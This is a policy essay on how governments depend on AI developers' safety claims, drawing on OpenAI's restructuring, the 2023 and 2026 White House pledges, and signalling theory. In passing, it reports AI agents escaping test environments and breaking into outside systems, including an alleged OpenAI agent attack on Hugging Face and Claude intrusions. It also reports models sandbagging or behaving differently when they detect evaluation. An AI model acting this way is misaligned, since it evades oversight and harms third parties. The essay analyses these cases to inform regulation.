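# How governments and international bodies rely on what AI developers say about their governance and safety

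## What AI developers tell governments and why governments depend on it

Governments learn much of what they know about the most capable AI systems from the companies that build them. In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was reorganising its for-profit business. It told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that its nonprofit parent would keep control of the new company and that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board could halt the release of any model. Bonta agreed not to object, "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI had told him, according to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between the company and the California Attorney General's Office.

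A representation is a statement by a developer, to the public or to an official body, about its safety practices, test results, incidents, plans or corporate control. What OpenAI told Bonta is an example. Officials rely on a representation when they make a decision that they would have made differently if they had thought it was false. The representations with the most at stake come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

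Bonta's decision counts as reliance because the memorandum ties the decision to the statements. His non-objection holds only if nothing material has changed in OpenAI's business since it supplied the information and OpenAI left out no fact material to his review. Most cases are less clear. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary safety accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would now stick to self-regulation. But the administration might have chosen self-regulation without the accord, in which case it did not rely on the companies' promises.

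Governments can investigate a developer at length and still rely on its promises. California Attorney General Bonta's office spent a year and a half investigating and negotiating, according to its statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reached a parallel decision after hiring outside lawyers and a financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Although a financial adviser can value a nonprofit's shareholding, no adviser could establish in October 2025 that the safety committee would one day stop a profitable release. Bonta nevertheless told the public that he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized", which presented the company's promise to Californians as an assurance from the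 state.

### Five kinds of statement

Nobody can check a promise about future conduct on the day a company makes it. In the September 2026 accord, the companies promised "robust internal controls", an outside auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord is a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise to a government or summit that carries no legal penalty of its own. It follows a set of commitments made to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that nobody had created a way to monitor what the companies did about those earlier commitments. A promise is far easier to check when it includes a date and a number. OpenAI promised Bonta that within a year one more director would sit only on the nonprofit's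 board. *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by campaigners hostile to the company, concedes that OpenAI kept this promise by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, about six weeks before the deadline.

Other statements describe what a company does now. Many appear in a safety framework, a document in which the company sets out which risks it tests for and which results require which safeguards. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that Meta uses threat modelling, in which staff map how someone might misuse a model. Frameworks also contain promises to add particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular level of ability. They differ in which risks they cover, where they set the thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one, so two companies can both truthfully report having a framework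 while committing to quite different things.

Companies publish test results in system cards, which are reports released with a model that describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. A card might give the model's score on a test of whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. Officials also receive some results privately, because new rules in California, New York and the European Union require confidential periodic reports. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on what developers should disclose, publicly or confidentially, about models they use internally.

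Companies use incident reports to tell officials that something has gone wrong. Two 2025 laws on frontier developers set deadlines for these reports, 15 days under California's SB 53 and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, according to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). A deadline helps only if the company has noticed the incident. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's own AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

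Some claims concern who within a company's structure can overrule whom. OpenAI's new company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. OpenAI said that the nonprofit alone would appoint the company's directors, and that on safety and security those directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. It also said that the safety committee could halt a release even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit it.

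Claims like these need close reading. Under the California Attorney General's Office memorandum, the nonprofit keeps its power to appoint directors only "so long as" it holds a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up. The Delaware Department of Justice's announcement lists the same power without that condition. The *OpenAI Report Card* campaigners also object that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit on the company board they oversee.

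### Why officials depend on the companies

Governments depend on what AI developers tell them because of an information asymmetry, meaning that developers know facts about their systems that governments cannot see. Developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they disclose only part of this.

The information gap is widest for systems that a company has not released. Once a model is public, users report problems, and researchers and competitors examine it. A model used only inside the company produces no such information, as Kwon and Casper point out, though it may be the company's most capable. It may also run with fewer safeguards, because staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Officials need information to know what to demand, but can get that information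 only by demanding it. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators request code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would still have to know which company to investigate.

Regulators of older hazardous industries have better access to safety information than AI regulators do. US nuclear facilities have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit detailed trial protocols before testing begins. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, AI developers provide summaries of risk but keep the underlying evaluation data. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for verifying those summaries independently.

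Companies have some good reasons to withhold information. Publishing training methods would hand them to competitors, and a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for giving outside auditors deep access but accept that many details relevant to safety should stay confidential. The same secrecy can also hide a weak test or the use of unlicensed training data, and an official who reads only the public version cannot tell why information was withheld. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that developers who did let outsiders in typically used one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. The developer could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings.

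Some governments have set up safety institutes, official bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of training a single state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. That is more than AISI's annual budget, so the institute cannot afford to rebuild a model to check how its developer made it.

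The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is in a weaker position. It is a "tiny" division with no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

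American officials also need developers' consent to see a model early. Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June 2026, created a classified test of models' hacking abilities. If a participating developer's model crosses the test's threshold, the government asks for up to 30 days of access before the developer releases it to selected partners. The scheme is voluntary, as the Federation of American Scientists explains in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

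The best AI models also improve significantly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Some current rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve results by using more computing power when a model runs, which a training threshold does not count. Officials who want to know how much difference this makes have to ask the developers.

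### Decisions that can rest on a statement

Governments already base highly consequential decisions about model releases partly on evaluations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Officials may be taking a company's word on other matters as well as releases.

| Decision | What officials may be taking on trust | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to legislate | Companies already test and audit themselves well enough | The September 2026 accord, whose signatories left writing its steps into law for some later time |
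| What a law requires | A company can judge when its own model has changed enough to need reassessment | EU rules for general-purpose AI, which leave that judgement to the provider (Kwon and Casper) |
| Whether to approve or buy | Safeguards and lines of control exist and will last | California's and Delaware's decisions not to object to OpenAI's reorganisation |
| How to respond to an incident | What happened, how far it spread and whether it is over | A developer's report to California under SB 53 |
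| What to tell other states | Domestic companies test for a danger and would hold back a model that failed | An assurance that a minister gives at a summit |

A government's decision to rely on developers' promises can limit the information it has for later decisions. If it passes no law because companies have promised audits, it will have little besides those audits to consult when an incident occurs, or to show a foreign government that asks whether its companies are careful. The answer matters because a country may be reluctant to slow its own developers if it thinks other countries are not taking comparable measures.

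### How a statement can mislead

In the simplest case, a company makes a statement it knows is false. Often only its employees can expose the falsehood. SB 53 protects some employees who come forward, but the RAISE Act has no such protection.

A company can also leave out a material fact, meaning one that would have affected the decision, without writing anything untrue. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Outsiders can notice when a promised document is missing. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over its models, and has not done so, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). It is much harder to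 spot a paragraph left out of a document that was published.

Other statements are true when a company makes them but later go out of date. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of internal use but does not define which changes call for an earlier update. Bonta's lawyers tried to address the problem by contract. Besides the condition that nothing material had changed, OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before its nonprofit consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission.

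Finally, the company may believe what it says and be wrong, because the tests are unreliable. Models can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions, which inflates their scores. In experiments, some have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. A developer could have published those scores honestly and still misled anyone who read them as evidence of reliability.

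When a government is deciding whether to allow a release, a developer's sincere error can do as much harm as a lie, because the harm depends on what the model does, not on what the developer believed. The usual defences against lying do little to catch such errors. The threat of a fine for deception gives a company no reason to revise a belief it holds in good faith, and employees cannot report a flaw that none of them has noticed. A developer's record of honesty may make officials less inclined to check its claims. If several developers use the same faulty test, they will all be wrong together, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Verification can catch these errors because it establishes whether a statement is true without relying on the speaker's word.

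A company's intention still matters to a court deciding on punishment and to officials deciding how far to trust the company next time, but it can be hard to establish. In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over what he calls deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). His office alleges in its complaint that OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experimental testing under strict control, and then "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. If staff ignored the signs, the company had reason to know that its assurance no longer held, but if they missed them, it may have gone on believing what it had said. If the allegations are true, an official who relied on the assurance was equally exposed in either case.

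## When a company's statement deserves belief: results from economic theory

When a company says it is safe, an official has to decide how much to change their opinion of it. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s, mostly with salesmen, job applicants and corporate managers in mind. Their answer depends on how much more likely a safe company is to make the statement than an unsafe one. If both are equally likely to make it, the official should not change their opinion.

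### Cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Suppose a government must decide whether to rely on a company's assurance that its safeguards work, and it puts the chance that they do at 0.6. Relying on the assurance gains the government 10 if the safeguards work and loses it 30 if they don't, in whatever unit it uses to weigh benefits against harms. Imposing outside checks yields 0 either way, because the checks prevent the harm but use up the benefit.

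Before the company says anything, reliance is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so the government imposes checks. If p is the probability that the company is sound, reliance is worth 10p − 30(1 − p), which is above zero only when p exceeds 0.75.

Now the company announces, "We are sound." An unsound company has just as much to gain from escaping the checks and loses nothing by saying so, so it makes the same announcement. Because every company says it, the probability that the company is sound stays at 0.6, and the government still imposes checks. Deciding to trust the statement would not help, since unsound companies would then have every reason to copy it. Sound companies, which are six in ten of the total, also lose out, because they go through checks they did not need and cannot avoid them by making any statement.

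A company's statements can convey some information when the company and the official want similar things. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a well-informed speaker whose aims differ somewhat from the listener's will reveal only the range in which the truth lies. Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The official wants to give the company exactly as much freedom as the model's safety warrants, and the company wants 0.1 more. The official can't rely on exact figures, because the company would inflate them. But the company can truthfully say "low" for anything under 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The official responds with the midpoint of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If the company wants at least 0.25 more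 than the official would grant, the official can learn nothing from even these two answers.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can be completely honest if its interests are identical to the listener's, but no statement changes anything if their interests are directly opposed. A developer and a government both want to avoid a disaster, so their interests are not directly opposed. But a company that wants to avoid government checks will want to avoid them whether or not its practices are sound.

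### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose the law now punishes false assurances, and fear of punishment stops 80% of unsound companies from giving them. Out of 100 companies, 60 are sound and say so, 8 are unsound but claim to be sound, and 32 are unsound and say nothing. A company that makes the statement is now sound with probability 0.6/0.68, or about 0.88, so the government does better by relying on the statement than by checking. It relies on the 68 companies that make the statement and checks the 32 that don't. It gains an average of 3.6 per company, compared with 0 if it checked everyone and 6 if it knew which companies were sound.

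With these payoffs, the government can rely on a company's assurance if the law deters only slightly more than half of the unsound companies from giving one. A larger potential loss raises the probability of soundness that the government needs. If relying on an unsound company would lose the government 100 instead of 30, reliance is worthwhile only when that probability is above 100/110, or about 0.91, so 0.88 is no longer enough. An official could therefore reasonably accept an assurance about a customer-service chatbot and reject the same assurance, from the same company under the same law, about a model that can break into power grids.

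If a company keeps what it gains from a false statement even when caught, a fine deters lying when the fine multiplied by the probability of detection exceeds that gain. If a false statement brings in $500 million and officials detect one falsehood in ten, the fine must exceed $5 billion, whereas California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. If officials detected half of all falsehoods, a fine of just over $1 billion would be enough.

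Better detection also deters companies that large fines cannot. No company can pay more than it has, so a fine of ten times the gain may be impossible to collect when the gain is very large. Also, with q at 0.1, a $6 billion fine deters only companies that would gain less than $600 million from the lie, and those that would gain more may well be the ones with the most capable models.

Officials may also fine an honest company by mistake, with probability r. That company will still speak up only if rF is less than B, so the fine has to lie between B/q and B/r. With B at $500 million, q at 0.1 and r at 0.02, any fine between $5 billion and $25 billion works. If investigators were as likely to fine an honest company as a dishonest one, no fine would separate the two, so a large penalty is useful only if the investigation can tell true statements from false ones.

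### What silence reveals

Officials can also learn from what a company leaves out, if the company could have proved it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and cannot lie on the label, because buyers can count the apples later. A box with no label must be empty, since a seller with three apples would have earned more by printing "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best by printing the true number.

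Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a closely related result for "games of persuasion", in which an interested party chooses which evidence to show a decision-maker. One of his examples is a regulated firm facing a regulator. The decision-maker responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the firm's best reply is to disclose everything.

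Suppose a safety test gives grades from 1 to 5, all equally likely. If every company kept quiet, officials would assume each had the average grade of 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 would publish their grades. The average among the silent companies would then fall to 2, so companies with a 3 would publish. That would lower the average to 1.5, so companies with a 2 would publish too. Only companies with a 1 would stay silent, and everyone would know that a silent company had a 1.

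If this worked in practice, governments would hardly need disclosure laws. A law against lying would be enough, as long as officials assumed the worst about anything a developer left out. But officials must also be able to act on their suspicion. American officials need a developer's consent to test a model before release, so a developer may lose very little by telling them nothing.

The result also applies only to claims that someone can check. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor, which nobody can verify because "best" is too imprecise. AI companies' September 2026 promise of "robust internal controls" has the same defect. Until someone specifies which controls count as robust, a company with weak controls can make that promise as freely as one with strong ones.

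Silence is also much weaker evidence of bad news when a company might have nothing to report. Milgrom acknowledged that his model assumes the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the firm's earnings. In one, investors cannot tell whether the manager has any information to withhold. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken give the simple example of a test that is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result keeps quiet, and buyers cannot distinguish that seller from one whose test was inconclusive.

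If 30% of tests give no clear result in the earlier example of 100 companies, 60 of them sound, then 42 sound companies have good results and publish them. Of the 58 that stay silent, 28 are hiding bad results and 30 have nothing to report. Only 18 of those 30 are sound, so a silent company is sound with probability 18/58, or about 0.31. Under Grossman's assumptions, the probability would be zero. An official who would block a model after a bad result, but only impose checks in a doubtful case, would therefore only impose checks on the 28 companies hiding bad results. Requiring every developer to run a specified test and publish the outcome by a set date would make hiding bad results harder, though officials would still have to confirm that an "inconclusive" test really was inconclusive.

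Disclosure can also harm the company, for example by revealing its methods to competitors. If the harm from publishing is equivalent to 0.6 of a grade, a company with a 2 gains only 0.5 by distinguishing itself from the companies with a 1, so it stays silent too. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that voluntary sharing between AI labs and the US government would probably be insufficient as transparency became more expensive (CNAS, 2025).

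A company can publish a great deal and still leave out facts that matter. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts from a seller who has many. The seller reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Someone who has only an afternoon to read a system card of several hundred pages could likewise assume that the test results left out of its summary are no better than the worst one included.

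### Costly signals

A company that cannot prove its claim can still stake money on it. Grossman's examples include a lawyer who charges far more for winning than for losing, and a manufacturer that offers a warranty against breakdowns. Suppose a developer promises to pay for any harm its model causes, up to $10 billion. If a sound company has a 1% chance of causing harm on that scale, the promise costs it $100 million on average. An unsound company with a 20% chance would pay $2 billion on average. If approval is worth $500 million, only the sound company will offer the warranty. This works only if the company could pay $10 billion and a court could trace the harm to its model, and both become doubtful in the worst disasters.

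A warranty is one kind of costly signal, an act or statement that an unsafe or dishonest company would find too expensive to imitate. The idea comes from Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling*, in which, as Milgrom summarises it, talented workers buy more education to show employers their talent. This works because less talented workers find education harder to obtain. Suppose that passing a demanding outside review costs a sound AI company $200 million and an unsound one $900 million, since the unsound company must keep repairing its system and trying again. If approval is worth $500 million, only the sound company will seek it. If the review cost each company $200 million, both would seek approval and officials would learn nothing. Heavy spending on safety is therefore weak evidence that a company is safe, unless the same spending would have hurt an unsafe company more.

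Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways national leaders can make their statements credible. They can tie their hands, such as by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money up front, as when they mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilisation does both at once, because it costs money and also improves the chance of winning a war, and that this makes bluffing possible. Some safety spending also has two effects. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, so even a company that cared nothing for safety might pay for it.

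Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), using four kinds of costly signal from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021).

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | Large investments in test facilities |
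| Instalment costs | In the future, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continuing verification, or tracking how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though later conduct can recover some of it | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

One of CSET's case studies compared Anthropic with OpenAI. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, which meant giving up revenue. CSET judged that this made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. OpenAI published a detailed system card with GPT-4, but CSET found that it was a less effective signal because the earlier launch of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to hurry their own safety reviews. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, was on OpenAI's board at the time. The comparison depends on inferring the motive for a delay, and an outsider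 cannot easily tell whether a company is waiting out of caution or because its product is not ready.

A more recent delay is just as hard to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some model work and slowed the release of its Astra model. The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework. Toner, who had since left the board, called the pause a positive sign. Yet a careless company might also pause if it had lost confidence in its own model. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause, so it may also have benefited the company. The less the delay hurt OpenAI overall, the less officials can infer from it.

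Signals can also lose credibility over time. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn of a "power shift", after which the sender has so much more to gain from breaking its word that the original cost looks trivial, and a "type shift", in which the sender's aims change, perhaps because different people are in charge. Companies face both problems. A developer may be less willing to keep a promise once its next model is worth ten times as much, and the managers who made the promise may have left by then. Axios lists several recent departures from OpenAI, including that of the head of safety systems.

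### Making claims checkable

Many of these difficulties ease if outsiders can test what a company says. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed ways to turn developers' principles into "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can assess using evidence and argument. Two of the report's five lead authors worked at OpenAI. A company would be making a verifiable claim if it said that an outside team had attacked its system for four weeks and that it had fixed every serious flaw within 30 days, but not if it said only "We take security seriously".

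Several of the 2020 report's ten recommendations would raise q, the chance of detecting a falsehood. Outside auditors could examine confidential records and say whether a claim is accurate without publishing the company's secrets. Audit trails, which are records of how a company built and used a system, would let investigators reconstruct how an accident happened. Developers could pay bounties to people who find flaws in their systems and share information about incidents. The report also recommended that at least one developer measure in detail how much computing power a single project used. Public funding for computing power would let academics test industry's claims themselves.

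Some of the other recommendations help a company check whether its own claims are true. In red-team exercises, staff or outsiders use an attacker's methods to look for weaknesses. Interpretability research aims to explain how a model produces its outputs.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledged limits to these proposals in 2020, writing that some important claims cannot be verified, that techniques for auditing AI systems did not yet exist, and that somebody would have to pay for the audits. Auditors also need reasons to be truthful. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can favour one that finds little, and officials who accept the audit are then relying on the word of a firm that depends on the company, instead of the company's own word. Brundage and colleagues suggested that auditors' concern for their reputations or a licensing system might help, though they doubted that licensing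 would suit such a varied field.

### Whether reputation keeps companies honest

One possible objection is that no fine or audit is needed, because a company caught lying would lose far more in sales. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gave this argument its standard form. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises the model as one in which sellers maintain high quality to protect the profits they expect from future prices above their costs.

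The loss of customers after a lie is exposed then works like a fine. If V is the present value of the profits a company would lose, lying is unprofitable when the probability of exposure (q) times V exceeds the gain from lying (B). With B at $500 million and q at 0.1, V must exceed $5 billion, which at a 10% discount rate is equivalent to losing $500 million in profit every year from then on. A leading AI company could plausibly have that much business at stake, but it is less clear that it would lose it if exposed.

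Buyers in Klein and Leffler's model eventually find out whether the product is good, but a customer whose AI coding assistant works well may never learn that the developer's internal tests were careless. Even a customer who does find out may stay, because the danger falls mostly on other people. Governments may also have few alternatives, since an official who catches a developer in a falsehood cannot simply switch to another source of information about that developer's models.

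Reputation works better when the people watching are well informed and free to leave. A company's researchers see far more than its customers do, and competitors want to hire them. If Freedman is right that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause, the researchers' opinion of the company affected a decision about its models. But employees who own shares may gain from a successful stock market listing, so they may have less reason to leave or speak up just before one.

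For reputation to keep a developer honest, the developer must also care enough about the future. Patell and Guest note that countries hold each other to account through repeated dealings, which do little to restrain a country that expects soon to be too powerful to punish. A developer that expected its next model to give it a permanent lead would have a similar reason to care less about its reputation.

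Anthropic's experience shows how competition can outweigh a public promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) said that the new version of its policy reinforced what had worked and made its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company announced the change openly, so this was not a case of deception. But an official who had relied on the old pledge, expecting Anthropic to keep it to avoid embarrassment, would have been wrong.

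### Unknown quantities and honest mistakes

Economic theory gives the condition qF > B but not the values of its terms. B depends on the value of a few months' lead over competitors, which the company knows far better than any regulator. The probability of detection, q, is even harder to estimate, because officials count only the falsehoods they find. Three known cases could mean that companies told six lies and officials caught half, or that they told 100 and officials caught 3%. A fine large enough to deter lying in the first case would be far too small in the second.

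Even well-set penalties for lying do not deter companies that are sincerely mistaken. If 20 of the 40 unsound companies in the example of 100 believed they were sound, a law that stopped every deliberate lie would still leave 80 companies making the statement, 60 of them correctly. The probability that any one of them is sound would be 0.75, the point at which relying on the statement stops being better than imposing checks. If more than 20 were mistaken, the government would do better to impose checks, however severe the fine.

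Fining companies for false statements made in good faith would give them a reason to test more thoroughly, but this helps only if the tests can find the problem. Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of the companies' safety efforts would depend partly on "how hard it is to verify alignment internally". Alignment means whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. If a developer cannot verify this, officials cannot learn it from the developer's statements, even honest ones.

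## Pledges that governments accepted in place of rules

The US government has twice accepted a set of safety promises from leading AI companies when no federal law covered the same issues. President Joe Biden's administration announced the first set in July 2023, and President Trump signed the second with six companies in September 2026. Neither text includes a penalty for breaking the promises.

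### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made commitments on 21 July 2023. Eight more (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House had moved quickly; Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of leading labs only in May 2023.

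The companies made eight commitments. They would attack their own models before release to find dangerous abilities, share information about risks with each other and governments, protect unreleased model weights, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study AI's risks to society, and build systems that help with problems such as disease and climate change.

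Anyone could see whether a company had published a report on its new model, but almost nobody outside the company could see how well it guarded the model's weights. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, pointed out soon after the announcement that even a company that kept every promise had a lot of freedom. The commitments did not explain how test results would affect the decision to release a model, so a company could find a dangerous ability, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test. The companies also promised to release model weights "only when intended", which let each company decide when to release them.

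The July commitments that mentioned particular models also applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. No model then on the market qualified. "Current" could mean July 2023, in which case the promises apply to every model that has since overtaken GPT-4 and its rivals. It could also mean the time of each new release, in which case they apply only to a model more powerful than everything already released, and a company whose models never take the lead would not have to test any of them.

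The September version covered models more powerful than their own developer's previous best, rather than the industry's best. Suppose the industry's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a smaller company's best scores 60. If the smaller company builds a model that scores 70, the September version covers it but the July version does not. This mattered for new signatories such as IBM and Salesforce, which were not competing to build the world's most powerful model. Neither version covered a cheap model slightly weaker than its developer's best, however many people used it. Neither gave a way to measure power, so each company judged for itself which models counted.

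The July signatories intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but they did not specify whose regulations. California, New York and the European Union now have rules on some of these issues, so a company could argue that parts of its pledge have lapsed. A critic could reply that no federal law has replaced those parts. No official was responsible for settling such questions or monitoring the companies. Academics, including Wang and colleagues, later scored the companies' compliance.

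Ee and O'Brien wondered whether the commitments would be a step towards regulation or an obstacle to it. At first they looked like a step towards it. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected their weights and what their red-team tests had found. The companies had already promised in July to do this protecting and testing. The order did not make a model's release depend on passing a test. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting requirement after less than 15 months. The voluntary promises had no legal force for a president to revoke, and they remained in place on paper.

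### The White House Accord of September 2026

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI), formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on 29 September 2026. Six executives signed for their companies: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Elon Musk (xAI). All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, did not sign the accord.

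The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another. It sets out "four layers of controls and audits", which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail. Suppose a company wants to stop its models from breaking into other people's computers. Its engineers would monitor the models for this during training and after release. A separate internal team would check that the monitoring worked and that staff fixed any faults. An outside auditor or evaluator would then assess the same controls independently. An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from all three and make sure the company dealt with the problems they found.

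*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's wording on hacking to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed test incidents. The three companies were therefore promising better control soon after reporting failures of control. This gives the promise a clear purpose, but a company with no new plan would make the same promise.

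The four layers share a weakness. The internal team and the outside auditor both assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company plans to review one in every hundred sessions in which its AI agents work unsupervised, an auditor can confirm that it does so, but the accord gives the auditor no standard for judging whether that is enough. The companies did agree to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, but they would then be writing the standards they have to meet.

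An internal team also has little effect if managers can overrule it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI lacked someone with the power to act on a warning. The board committee could fill that role, provided that warnings reach the directors before executives dismiss them.

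Webindia123's report made the accord sound stricter than it was, describing companies as "required" to adopt controls that the document "mandates". Mascellino wrote, more carefully, that companies "should" establish the four layers and that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories did add that they were committed to the steps whether or not the law required them. A foreign official who read only Webindia123's report could easily have believed that the United States had begun to regulate.

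Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said he expected it to work because the companies' own survival was at stake and they would "be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals do have a motive to expose each other's failures, but the accord gives them no right to inspect each other's controls or read the reports of each other's auditors.

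### The overseer and the first deadlines

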